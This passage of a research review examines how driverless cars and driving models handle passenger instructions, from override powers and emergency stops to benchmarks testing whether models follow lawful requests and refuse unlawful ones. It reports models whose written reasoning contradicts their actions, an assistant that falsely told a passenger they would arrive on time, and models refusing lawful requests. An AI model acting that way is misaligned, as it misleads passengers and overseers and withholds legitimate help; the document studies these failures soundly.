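| None | 2.88 | – |
| Best wording for each scene | 2.73 | 5.1% lower |
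| Average wording | 2.93 | 1.7% higher |
| Worst wording for each scene | 3.11 | 8.0% higher |

Passengers cannot count on the 5.1% improvement, because the researchers identified the best wording only after comparing the paths with what the driver did. Instructions of up to four words increased the error by 11%, while those of nine to twelve words reduced it by 1%. This is a problem for a request as short as "I'm late", which also doesn't name a manoeuvre.

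The error measures how far the model's path is from one human's path, so a low error does not show that the model understood the request or obeyed the law. The model was prompted to put the passenger's instruction first unless it was unsafe, but the prompt did not mention unlawful instructions. Paired tests of lawful and unlawful requests would be needed to measure whether the model refuses the unlawful ones.

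Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, point out that when language acts directly on a driving policy, a misunderstanding can immediately change how the car moves. If a language model instead outputs only a high-level decision, safety depends mainly on the planner that carries it out. This favours a command list if the planner is good, though the red-light examples show that a command can cause problems even when it is understood correctly.

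### Removing actions before the policy chooses

*Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) restricts the actions available to the policy. The policy chooses one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate every tenth of a second, and the simulator permits only those that keep acceleration and jerk within a comfort profile.

The permitted steering range shrinks quickly with speed. In a bend of radius *r*, a car at speed *v* has a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If the limit were 4 m/s², a car at 10 m/s could take a bend with a radius of 25 metres, but at 20 m/s it would need 100 metres. Most of a fixed set of steering choices would be too sharp at the higher speed. Reducing those to the limit would make them identical and leave the policy with little fine control. The researchers instead recalculate the permitted range at every step and spread all 91 choices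 across it.

The policies were trained on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested on 10,000 others, with two comfort profiles. The "normal" profile stays within what seated passengers find comfortable, and the "aggressive" profile allows the extremes of observed human driving.

| Comfort limits | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive | 96.9% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
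| Normal | 92.7% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Without limits, the policy exceeded even the aggressive profile's bounds in more than a quarter of its steps. Adding limits reduced violations to below 0.01%, and the few that remained occurred in situations such as the steering reaching its physical stop. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that a penalty in the reward could not guarantee this.

However, collisions more than tripled under the aggressive limits and rose almost fivefold under the normal ones. The researchers argue that the policy without limits owed its low collision rate to violent manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. But most passengers would accept a violent swerve if the alternative were a crash. A hard comfort limit wrongly puts comfort above avoiding a collision, so a car would need a looser limit for emergencies.

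The method limits comfort, not legality, but the same idea could enforce some traffic rules. To keep the car below a speed limit, the simulator would permit only

acceleration ≤ (speed limit − current speed) / 0.1 s

A car 0.2 m/s below the limit could then accelerate at no more than 2 m/s². Where the limit drops from 65 to 55 mph, the car must slow down before it reaches the sign, so the calculation must cover more than one step. Priority rules are harder still because the permitted actions depend on what other drivers do.

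### Following "I'm late" through the designs

Suppose a car is doing 58 mph behind a truck on a motorway with a 65 mph limit, the left lane is clear, and the passenger says "I'm late".

A language model given a command list has to match the passenger's remark to a command on it. The Autoware co-pilot might raise the maximum speed. This is lawful if the planner uses the lower of the passenger's figure and the posted limit, but a fixed cap of, say, 75 mph would not be enough. Autoware.Flex would ignore the remark unless its rule base had a suitable entry. The system with five planners could turn the remark into a left lane change followed by acceleration.

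*Drive My Way* treats "I'm running late" as an instruction to drive aggressively. The car would look for an earlier gap and accept a shorter distance to the vehicle ahead. If the language model had set the preferred speed at 70 mph, training would have rewarded 70 more than 65, unless the experts had corrected the figure.

*Comfort by Construction* does not process speech, but a designer could let the remark switch the car from the normal to the aggressive comfort profile. In the published test, the aggressive profile had fewer collisions than the normal one, whereas the aggressive style in *Drive My Way* had more failed runs. The results differ because the aggressive comfort profile lets the car brake and steer harder when it has to, while the aggressive style in *Drive My Way* lowers the time-to-collision threshold, so the car can get closer to danger.

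These designs can also work together. A language model could choose among listed styles, a trained policy could drive in the chosen style, and a runtime check could block anything unlawful. The passenger's words should be able to change the weights but never the legal limits or minimum safety margins.

Staying within the law limits what the car can offer. Over 20 miles, speeding up from 58 to 65 mph saves about 2.2 minutes. Speeding up to 75 mph would save another 2.5 minutes, and a passenger about to miss a flight may well want that extra time too.

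### Learning from people who break the law

A car that learns preferences from someone's past driving may also learn that person's violations. To match a driver's habits, *Drive My Way* rewards actions similar to the driver's own, so a driver who rolled through stop signs would teach the policy to do the same. Its dataset includes speed limits, stop signs and traffic signals, so a developer could find and remove unlawful driving before training.

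Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a mathematical safeguard. They start from traffic rules in temporal logic and the margin by which a path satisfies each one. Preferences enter only as positive weights on these margins, and in the simplest case a path's score is its smallest weighted margin. Here are three paths past a pedestrian, with illustrative numbers:

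| Path | Speed margin | Distance margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, closer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster, wider | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Unlawfully close | 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The weights determine which lawful path ranks highest. They can never raise the unlawful path above a lawful one, because multiplying a negative number by a positive weight leaves it negative. This guarantee covers only the rules written into the formula. In a pilot study, eight participants compared simulated drives at a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. Standard methods of learning preferences usually led to unsafe choices, but this method did not.

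Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, criticise other methods for assuming that people demonstrate and prefer safe behaviour. They extend the approach to rankings and demonstrations, which makes it more relevant to past driving. But they tested it on a simple robot and Formula 1 data, not on ordinary traffic.

A passenger's past driving, even when lawful, may be a poor guide to how they want to be driven. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), participants generally preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did, so a car that copied them would often be too aggressive for them as passengers. Their preferences also changed with the situation.

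### Other passengers and people outside the car

*Drive My Way* uses one person's profile at a time, and Luo and colleagues' model estimates one passenger's state. Neither has a way to resolve a conflict between a passenger who is late and another who feels sick. Averaging their preferences could leave the first late and the second still sick.

When passengers need different comfort limits, the simplest approach is to apply the strictest one. The profiles in *Comfort by Construction* are nested, so a drive within the normal limits also satisfies the aggressive ones. One passenger can then slow everyone down, but a few lost minutes usually matter less than nausea. This approach doesn't work for choosing routes or destinations, because no option is a stricter version of another. The car would have to ask the group or follow whoever booked the trip.

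People outside the car have no say in how it drives, yet a shorter gap or a quicker merge can force another driver to brake even when it is lawful. But other drivers do not always want the most cautious car. In *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving* (2018), a small study, participants were more willing to share the road with a car that adapted to surrounding traffic, including by speeding up to match other cars. They also said they would judge its passengers less harshly.

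A passenger's approval does not make it safe to reduce other people's safety margins. A passenger who chooses a rougher ride bears most of the discomfort, but one who chooses a shorter time to collision also puts the people in the next car at risk. Makers could therefore set the same minimum gap and minimum time to collision for every driving style, and let passengers only increase them.

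## What a passenger should be allowed to override

Some passenger requests would break traffic law, such as driving 75 mph in a 65 mph zone to catch a flight, or running a red light because someone is hammering on the window. There are three main positions on how the car should respond. The narrowest lets passengers choose the destination, stop the car or call for help, but nothing more. A middle position lets the car's limits vary with circumstances and with values the passenger has declared. The widest lets a responsible person on board suspend safety behaviour in an emergency.

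### A destination, a stop and a call for help

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends that passengers in driverless taxis always be able to reach an emergency stop, for dangers the car may not detect, such as a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers or a collapsing bridge. When someone uses it, the car first looks for a place to stop outside the traffic lanes. If none is immediately available, it stops in its lane and may stay there until the fleet operator lets it continue.

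Because this can leave the car stopped in fast traffic, the consortium also wants designers to discourage misuse, for instance with warning labels or a button that takes two motions to activate. But a control that deters misuse may also be too difficult for someone with limited use of their hands. The consortium asks designers to consider accessibility and leaves the choice of deterrent to further research.

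A year later, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommended that every fleet-managed driverless car have an emergency stop, an emergency call or both. The consortium's director, Edward Straub, describes both in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The stop brings the car to a controlled halt, after which fleet staff may restart it. The call connects the passenger to fleet staff, who can reroute the car or make it pull over. According to ANSI (2020), the American standards institute, the consortium wants both to be noticeably different from ordinary trip changes.

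A car with only a call button meets the 2020 recommendation but not the 2019 one, and the difference matters if nobody answers the call. Straub compares the passenger to someone in an elevator, who can stop it or ask for help but doesn't control or supervise it. The comparison describes the division of authority well, but it fits the risk less well because a stopped elevator has no traffic coming up behind it.

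Current robotaxis stay close to the narrow position. Waymo's riders can tap "Pull over" to end a trip early, and the car looks for a safe place to stop unless they cancel the request. Waymo's *In-car features* lets them use the screens, seats and windows but no other controls. Waymo has since introduced a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini model, which is still in beta (Waymo, 2026). Passengers can ask it to have the car pull over, but Android Authority reports that it cannot control the car's movement or route.

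Zoox support staff confirm a rider's request to pull over before the car acts on it. Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) warns that the car will pull over only when conditions are safe. Emergency door handles let riders out if they cannot reach support.

Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals. According to the *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), riders can change the destination in the app or press a STOP button between the dome lights, which makes the car pull over as soon as it safely can. If they are in imminent danger, or the car does not respond, they can pull the door lever fully upwards. This releases the door mechanically, and the car ends the trip and stops in its lane, although at highway speeds it might pull over instead.

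Stopping the car helps when the danger is inside it but can make things worse when the danger is outside. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* notes that nearly all the tools available to Waymo's riders are indirect. Riders can contact emergency services or support, change the destination, add a stop or ask the car to pull over. Changing the destination won't make the car move if someone is standing in front of it.

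### Negotiating with the car

A passenger who cannot command the car may try to persuade it. In *Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction*, Stampf, Colley and colleagues (2024) put 14 people in a virtual-reality car on its way to a bakery. The car would arrive at 18:02, two minutes after the bakery closed, and would not exceed the speed limit. Each participant made the trip six times. On one trip, the car rejected requests without speaking. On the other five, a language model replied with strategies such as explaining the risks, distracting the passenger or appealing to social norms.

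Five participants bargained for a few more kilometres per hour or argued that the road was empty. One claimed to be in an emergency. Explanations made the refusal less frustrating. On a 21-point scale, average frustration was 16.4 with the silent car and 10.0 with an assistant that asked about the passenger's urgency and explained the risks. Even with that assistant, 10 of the 14 participants wanted to take over the driving, compared with 13 in the silent car.

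Some conversations led to a lawful solution, such as phoning the bakery. But the researchers had instructed the model to act as a driver, and it twice refused to phone because calling while driving would be unsafe. It also once wrongly told a passenger that they would arrive on time.

The study was small, and people who make the same late trip six times may test the car's limits more than ordinary passengers would. Still, if saying "emergency" lets the car go faster, some passengers will say it when there is no emergency.

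### Limits that vary with declared values

*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a car's priorities should depend on the situation. Its "value-aligned operational design domain" adds a hierarchy of goals to the usual list of roads and conditions. The car may trade these goals off by itself only while certain conditions hold. The designers also specify how confident the car must be that each condition holds, and who takes over the decision when the car leaves the domain.

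In one example, a car on a highway balances lower emissions, a shorter trip and smoother traffic flow. The driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time, so if the trip normally takes 50 minutes, the car may save energy as long as it expects to arrive within 60. When it is 85% confident that the trip will take more than 60 minutes, it asks the driver what to do. When it is 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

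AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) explains that arriving on time may matter more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, while the reverse may be true on a leisure trip. A passenger who says "I'm late" could therefore make the car stop saving energy. This would not permit speeding, because the designers define each domain in advance to fit traffic rules and safety goals. They could make the speed limit one of the goals the car may trade off, but it would then be a penalty rather than a hard constraint.

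It is safer to change a limit based on circumstances the car can observe than on what the passenger says matters. The car can use its sensors and map to check that it is on a highway in normal traffic, but it cannot check whether a meeting is important.

Handing over control is also harder when there is no driver. A passenger without controls can answer a question about travel time but cannot steer the car off the highway. Rakow and colleagues also allow a handover to a remote operator, with a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer comes in time. They do not test the design, and they leave open how often a car may disregard a value before people should consider the car misaligned.

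### Rules written by the passenger

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *µDrive*, let users program the car's behaviour. A µDrive rule has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and, usually, an event that ends it. One example is for a motorway in Madeira, where the researchers say drivers may legally go 10 km/h over the normal limit in good weather:

when the car enters a motorway, if there is no rain, fog or snow, raise the maximum speed by 10 km/h until the car leaves the motorway

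The cited source for the legal exception is a Reddit post. A passenger may have no better source, and the rule includes no check that the exception exists.

Another action, `comply_signs`, determines whether the car obeys traffic signs. The researchers warn that letting the car break rules may be dangerous in general, but think it could help in an emergency if the user also adjusts settings such as speed and stopping distance. The `launch` action starts a stationary car, including one waiting at a junction.

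Users can also give any of these actions as a live command, which takes priority over a stored rule. That makes sense for an emergency stop but is risky for traffic signs, because a panicking passenger could use one command to cancel an owner's rule that the car must always obey signs.

The researchers tested whether µDrive could make a car obey traffic law more often. They ran 20 simulations of each of ten scenes in which Baidu's Apollo tended to break traffic law, cause a collision or get stuck. Apollo alone complied with the law in 0% to 40% of runs, depending on the scene, but with µDrive it complied in every run. One µDrive rule reduced the car's speed to 15 km/h within 100 metres of a junction. Most commands took effect in about a tenth of a second, though lane changes took about a second.

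These results show that someone who knows both the law and the car's weaknesses can correct its driving. The researchers already knew what would go wrong in each scene, whereas a passenger would have to recognise the problem in time. They did not test rules written by ordinary passengers or report what happened when the car ignored signs.

### Suspending safety limits in an emergency

The best arguments for giving passengers more authority come from emergencies in which stopping or staying put is the dangerous choice. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2022), in *I have to get out NOW from my autonomous vehicle*, describes a town threatened by a wildfire. The car is programmed not to drive through heavy smoke, but there may be no other way out, and the passenger might prefer a risky drive to staying.

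An attacker might threaten a passenger while the car waits at a traffic light, and the passenger might want it to drive away. A passenger might also suspect that the police officer stopping the car is an impostor and want to keep going until an emergency dispatcher confirms the officer's identity.

Human drivers can make such decisions if they accept responsibility for the consequences, which may include injuring the attacker. Koopman objects that a driverless car may have nobody on board who can take that responsibility. The passenger might be an eight-year-old travelling alone or an adult too drunk to drive. Requiring a qualified driver and manual controls would solve this problem but exclude many of the people who stand to gain most from driverless cars.

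The maturity a passenger needs also depends on the request. Koopman thinks an eight-year-old should probably not be able to leave a school vehicle in the middle of a highway to avoid school. But a 14-year-old might be mature enough to demand a stop if the car is about to drive into floodwater, or to get a younger sibling out of a cabin filling with smoke.

Remote staff could make the decision instead. Koopman objects that they are expensive and that passengers may have to wait too long for an answer. In a wildfire, many cars would need help at once, while the fire was also disrupting emergency services. Koopman proposes no particular rule, but argues that designers who fail to set a consistent policy have still made a policy choice.

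### The powers of a remote operator

In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) suggest a limit on what remote operators may override. They designed a tablet interface for sending high-level commands, such as "Bypass from Left", to a stuck car, and tested a prototype with 14 people experienced in remote operation.

One paper proposes that an operator should be able to override a logical constraint but not a physical obstacle. If an animal blocks the lane and a solid line stops the car from going round it, the operator may let the car cross the line. If the operator directs the car into a wall or a deep puddle, the car should refuse. The paper makes this proposal in its discussion of the results and does not test it.

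Letting operators override logical constraints is reasonable because they can be trained, answer to an employer and have no personal reason to hurry. German law gives a technical supervisor a similar power to approve manoeuvres. Giving passengers the same power would allow too much, because speed limits and red lights are also logical constraints, and a passenger who was merely late could override both.

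It also forbids too much, because the car would not enter floodwater even if staying put were more dangerous. Smoke is hard to classify, since the car can drive through it but may not be able to detect what is ahead.

One part of the proposal does carry over to passengers, which is that suspending a traffic rule need not switch off collision avoidance. If a passenger were allowed to make the car cross a solid line, collision avoidance could still stop the car from crossing while a truck was coming the other way.

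Tener and Lanir also see a smaller role for passengers, who could describe things the operator cannot see or get out and move a fallen branch. They caution that some passengers, such as children and people who are ill or drunk, may not make safe decisions. If passengers only supply information, the operator can weigh what they say before deciding.

### Adjustable crash ethics

A similar dispute concerns collisions that the car cannot avoid. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor propose a control that lets passengers, rather than manufacturers, choose how much weight the car gives to its passengers' lives compared with other people's. The settings run from altruistic through impartial to egoistic.

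Gogoll and Müller argue for one mandatory ethics setting in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They expect a free choice to produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone chooses what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose an egoistic setting lowers a user's own risk by one unit but adds three units in total to other people's. Each user gains by choosing it, but if everyone does, each user's risk falls by one unit because of their own choice and rises by an average of three because of other people's.

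This is a good argument against letting passengers shift risk onto others, and it applies equally to speeding. It is weaker against a passenger who wants to accept more risk to protect others, though anyone else in the car would also bear that risk.

### Seven requests

The table shows how the three positions would handle seven requests. The last column assumes that a sober adult faces a real emergency and accepts responsibility.

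| Request | Destination, stop and call only | Limits vary with declared values | A responsible person may suspend limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the destination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop in a no-stopping zone | Only as an emergency stop | Only as an emergency stop | Yes |
| Exceed the speed limit | No | No, but the car may drive right up to it | Yes, to escape danger |
| Cross a solid line round an obstruction | No, but the passenger can call fleet staff | Only if the designers allowed for it | Yes, when the way is clear |
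| Enter floodwater | No | No | Only if staying is more dangerous |
| Run a red light to escape an attacker | No, but the passenger can call for help | Only if the designers allowed for it | Yes, if there is a gap in the traffic |
| Cancel a safety stop | No | Only if the reason for it has passed | Only if staying is more dangerous |

A passenger may not need to decide whether the car crosses a solid line to get around a blocked lane, because a rule ranking can already allow it. Whether the car should grant the other requests depends on who bears the risk, whether anyone can undo the result, who can verify the emergency and whether the passenger is competent to judge it.

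Changing the destination normally puts nobody at extra risk. Entering floodwater mainly endangers the people in the car, so an adult travelling alone has a stronger claim to take that risk than one travelling with children or strangers. Speeding and running a red light endanger people outside the car who have not agreed to the risk. Catching a flight cannot justify that, but an immediate threat to someone's life might.

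A car can change its destination or stop at a passenger's request before anyone checks the reason, because the passenger can correct a mistaken destination and a car that has stopped unnecessarily can usually set off again. Stopping in a traffic lane still carries some risk. Requests to enter a junction or drive through water need a check beforehand, because nobody can undo a collision and a car that has driven into deep water may not get out again.

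Some emergencies are easier to verify than others. According to the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, a car with suitable cabin sensors might detect a hazard and stop without being asked. Outside cameras might show someone trying to break in. A passenger who says a relative is dying can't offer such evidence in time.

When checking a passenger's claim first would take too long, the operator can investigate afterwards and penalise misuse. The ride service MOIA warns in *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center* that misusing the emergency button on its test rides may lead to exclusion. A penalty can deter pranks but cannot undo the harm if a false claim has already caused a crash.

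In a wildfire, unlike the other emergencies, the car need not rely on the passenger's word. Authorities could notify fleet operators of an evacuation, and the operators could relax the smoke limit for every car in the area. Someone would still have to decide how much smoke the cars can handle, preferably before a fire starts.

Passengers need less competence to stop a car than to make it drive. A child can recognise smoke in the cabin, but even a sober adult may misjudge whether water on the road is too deep to drive through. Tesla bars children under 13 from the Cybercab. According to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*, the car has on-screen driving controls for emergencies, but first responders must call Tesla and show a badge to use them. Koopman raises the possibility of a "rider license" for passengers who want to use overrides. A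 licence could confirm a passenger's age and training, but not whether they are sober during a given ride.

Whether a passenger may cancel a stop should depend on who started it and why. Waymo lets riders cancel a pull-over that they requested. When the car pulls over because it has determined that this is safest, Waymo tells riders to keep their seat belts on and contact support. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium left open whether passengers should be able to abort an emergency stop. At the least, one passenger should not be able to cancel a stop that another requested, because someone who presses the stop button to escape a violent passenger needs the car to stay stopped.

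The attacker at the traffic light is the hardest case, because help may come too late and driving off endangers other people. One compromise would be an escape command that lets the car run the red light but keeps collision avoidance on. The car would leave when it found a gap in the cross traffic, and its recordings would help an investigator judge whether the threat was real. The command would not work if the attacker stood in front of the car, since collision avoidance would hold it there. To free the passenger, the car would have to drive at a person on the passenger's word, and someone could lie about a threat to make the car hit an innocent person.

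## Do driving models follow passengers' instructions and refuse unlawful ones?

A driving model that accepts requests in ordinary language can fail its passenger in three ways. It can ignore a lawful request, for instance by driving straight on after the passenger asks for a left turn. It can obey an unlawful request, such as one to run a red light. It can also refuse a lawful request, staying behind a slow truck when the passenger has asked to overtake and the next lane is clear. Ignoring and refusing a request can look the same to the passenger, but they need different remedies because a model that ignores requests has not learned to connect words with driving, while one that refuses too often misjudges danger.

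Testing only whether a car follows requests, or only whether it refuses unlawful ones, can give misleading results. A car that ignores every request will score well on refusals, as will one that obeys every request on following instructions. People disagree about which requests a car should refuse, but most tests so far use requests that hardly anyone would defend.

### The first tests

In *LMDrive*, Shao, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to drive in the CARLA simulator from camera images, laser scans and written instructions. About 5% of the instructions on their test routes were misleading, such as an order to change to the left lane on a single-lane road. Each misleading instruction lasted one or two seconds, and the car was supposed to reject it.

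The model also had to signal when it had finished an instruction. To teach it to reject misleading instructions, Shao and colleagues labelled these in the training data as finished after about one second. In their illustrated example, the model was told to turn right from a left-only lane, and it slowed down and kept to a safe path. But they reported only overall driving scores, not how often the model refused misleading instructions. A model that was slow to react to any instruction would also have ignored one that lasted a second or two.

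Other instructions did seem to affect the driving. When the researchers added warnings about hazards and red lights, one version's red-light violations fell from 0.92 to 0.50 per kilometre, though that was still very poor driving.

*SimLingo* (2025) addressed the problem of driving models ignoring instructions. Ordinary driving data has only one recorded path per scene, so a model can often predict the path from the image alone. SimLingo was therefore trained on data that paired the same scene with several instructions and a different action for each, a method called Action Dreaming. This slightly improved its driving, while training it to comment on scenes and answer questions about them had no effect on it.

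The model originally followed 83% of lane-change instructions, but that test checked only the path it predicted. When Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let it drive in simulation in *SafeDriveVLA*, it completed none of the lane changes they requested in words.

### One scene, two opposite requests

A single success does not show that words control the car, because the car might have done the same thing anyway. You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, therefore run each scene twice with opposite requests, both of them safe and feasible. The map, traffic, starting position and random seed are the same, and only the passenger's words differ. Let s₁ and s₂ be 1 if the car completes the respective request and 0 if it does not. The two main scores are averages over all pairs:

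single score = 100 × average of (s₁ + s₂) / 2

paired score = 100 × average of (s₁ × s₂)

If one request at a junction is to turn left and the other is to go straight, a car that always turns left completes one of the two, so its single score is 50. Its paired score is 0 because the two results are multiplied (1 × 0).

| Car | Single score | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Always turns left | 50 | 0 |
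| Chooses at random | 50 | 25 |
| Does what the passenger asks | 100 | 100 |

The random car, which is not part of the published example, shows that an occasional successful pair can also be luck.

The researchers built 64 such pairs in CARLA and worded each request three ways, for 384 runs per model. They built another 30 pairs in 23 street scenes reconstructed from real recordings. The requests range from turns and lane changes to holding a speed, parking in a named space and visiting two places in a given order. A run succeeds only if the car completes the whole request safely. A program with access to the hidden targets had completed both requests in every pair, so all of them were possible.

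| Model | Single score, CARLA | Paired score, CARLA | Single score, reconstructed scenes | Paired score, reconstructed scenes | Safety score, reconstructed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.24 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.07 | 1.04 | 11.67 | 0 | 100 |
| SimLingo | 7.81 | 1.04 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 68.33 |
| Alpamayo2-Super | – | – | 13.33 | 0 | 93.33 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-4B | 1.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 43.33 |

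The best paired score in CARLA was 1.04%, or two successes in 192 attempts. In the reconstructed scenes, one of the eight models' 240 attempts succeeded. SimLingo followed requests to drive at 3–7 km/h and at 8–12 km/h.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 never collided or left the road in the reconstructed scenes, but it did not complete any pair of instructions. In one scene, it stayed in its lane both when asked to stay and when asked to move left, and its progress score was 100 both times. Conventional driving scores would not show this failure to follow instructions. According to Xie and colleagues, NVIDIA is bringing an Alpamayo model to production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

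### Are the models ignoring the words?

Across the six main models in CARLA, 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart. Much of this follows from how rarely the models completed any request, so the figure does not by itself show that they ignore their passengers. Alpamayo 1.5, for example, completed about 8% of its requests. If those successes had been scattered at random, about 92% of them would have had no successful counterpart.

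The paths are better evidence. In the reconstructed scenes, opposite requests changed Alpamayo 1.5's position by a median of only 0.15 metres and, in tests about speed, its speed by 0.21 km/h. For SimLingo, the changes were 2.61 metres and 3.51 km/h. Requests made very little difference to four other models, which predicted paths for scenes recorded by Waymo. The reference paths for the two requests in a pair were 3.96 metres apart on average, but the models' paths differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

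LMDrive seems to have favored certain actions regardless of the instruction. It completed 47 requests. By chance, that would have produced about three pairs in which it completed both alternatives, but there were none. Fourteen of the requests worked in all three wordings, so the model was consistent, but only for one of the two alternatives.

In other cases, the car did only part of what was asked. Under weaker criteria that give credit for this, SimLingo's paired score in CARLA rises from 1.04 to 35.94, and Alpamayo 1.5's rises to 30.73. The true extent of instruction following therefore probably lies between the stricter and weaker scores. In the reconstructed scenes, though, Alpamayo 1.5's paired score is zero under both sets of criteria.

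A driving model's written reasoning can differ from what the car does, so checking the text alone is not enough. When told not to overtake a slow truck, Alpamayo 1.5 overtook it and described doing so. On another run, its text described a lane change while the car correctly stayed in its lane. A passenger who sees a sensible explanation on a screen cannot assume that the car will act on it.

### When the wording changes

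Passengers do not use standard phrases. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested LMDrive and a related model, BEVDriver, with reworded instructions on the same routes and in the same traffic. "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" became "Just up ahead, take a left", the vaguer "Make a turn up ahead" or a version with typing errors. Another, misleading instruction was to ignore the navigation and turn right. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for collisions and traffic violations.

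| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Typing errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Rewording instructions lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points on short routes. On long routes, both rewording and typing errors raised the score. The gain from typing errors was probably accidental, because the score on long routes fell by 5 points when Hamid and colleagues had GPT-4o write the errors instead of using fixed templates. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues had also found, using recorded drives, that an instruction's effect depends on its wording.

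The results for misleading instructions are harder to interpret. Turning right instead of left is usually lawful, and passengers are generally allowed to change the route. The benchmark counts the new turn as a failure because it takes the navigation system's route as correct. The results therefore show that an instruction can change the car's route, but not that the car will break the law when told to.

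A model can also commit fewer violations because it gets lost early and has less time to commit them. With reworded instructions on long routes, BEVDriver's score for avoiding collisions and violations rose from 0.82 to 0.96, but the share of the route it completed fell from 60% to 45%.

### Avoiding danger and offering a lawful substitute

*Language2Drive* also includes six requests that a car should not carry out as worded. Two are to park in an occupied space. The others are to overtake at once when that is unsafe, to follow another car less than one second behind, to drive at 14 metres per second (about 31 mph) or more despite a lower limit, and to cut in dangerously. The car should respond to two of the six requests with a refusal, two with a safe fallback and two with an alternative that respects the constraint.

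The six main models made 36 attempts. The car took the forbidden action the passenger requested in three attempts and passed the safety check in seven. In at least 26 it did neither, so poor driving was a bigger problem than obedience.

Only three attempts fully succeeded. All were refusals, two by LMDrive and one by Qwen-Drive. None of the 24 attempts that called for a fallback or an alternative fully succeeded. LMDrive passed the safety check in five of its six cases but never offered a successful fallback or alternative.

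A car can avoid danger by not carrying out an instruction, but to offer a substitute it must infer what the passenger wanted and find a lawful way to provide it. If a passenger asks to park in an occupied space, stopping short of the parked car avoids a collision but leaves the passenger in the aisle. If a passenger asks to go faster than the speed limit, a useful response is to drive at the limit where that is safe. A good substitute can also make the ride safer, because a late passenger whose car merely refuses may keep insisting or press the emergency stop.

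Six cases are too few to rank the models. According to You and colleagues, the cases also cannot be used to detect unnecessary refusals, because none is paired with a harmless version that the car should accept. The tested systems had no way to explain a refusal to the passenger, so the results cover only how the cars moved.

### Training a model to decide whether to comply

Xie and colleagues tested whether the same models would follow safe instructions and refuse dangerous ones. To test following, they used 210 simulated routes with no traffic and every light green, so the car had no good reason to refuse. To test refusal, they used 150 routes on which the instruction arrived just as it became dangerous. For example, they told the car to speed up to 15 metres per second as a pedestrian crossed, or to turn left without stopping at a red light.

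Before it acts, the SafeDriveVLA model must choose whether to carry out the passenger's instruction at once, carry it out cautiously, or override it. To train this choice, its developers used fixed rules to label recorded drives by what the expert driver did over the next 2.5 seconds. For example, a drive was labeled as complying if the expert promptly started a requested lane change, and as overriding if the expert never started it.

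A second network predicts how the scene would develop if the car strictly followed the instruction. The driving model uses this prediction to choose its mode. It is meant to change lanes as instructed when the prediction shows a clear lane, and to hold back when it shows a conflict.

| Model | Harmless instructions followed | Collisions after unsafe instructions | Traffic violations after unsafe instructions |
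|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.4% | 66 | 60 |
| SimLingo, told to prioritise instructions | 55.6% | 166 | 57 |
| SimLingo, told to prioritise safety | 55.6% | 60 | 61 |
| SafeDriveVLA without modes or prediction | 55.1% | 46 | 47 |
| SafeDriveVLA with modes only | 59.8% | 40 | 10 |
| Complete SafeDriveVLA | 83.0% | 38 | 9 |

Prompting SimLingo to prioritise instructions made it only slightly better at following harmless ones, but its collisions rose from 66 to 166. Prompting it to prioritise safety had little effect. A prompt is evidently a weak safeguard for a model that has not learned to recognise dangerous instructions.

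The modes account for most of the fall in traffic violations, from 47 to 10. The prediction mainly helps the model follow harmless requests, raising the share it follows from 59.8% to 83.0%. Most of the improvement in collisions comes from other parts of the design, since even without modes or prediction the model had 46 collisions, compared with 60 in SimLingo's best result.

The percentages somewhat understate how well the models follow harmless instructions. After one failed manoeuvre, the benchmark counts all later manoeuvres on that route as failures, because the car is no longer where it should be. But this rule applies to every model, and it does not explain why SimLingo completed no lane changes while SafeDriveVLA completed 64% of left lane changes and 72% of right ones.

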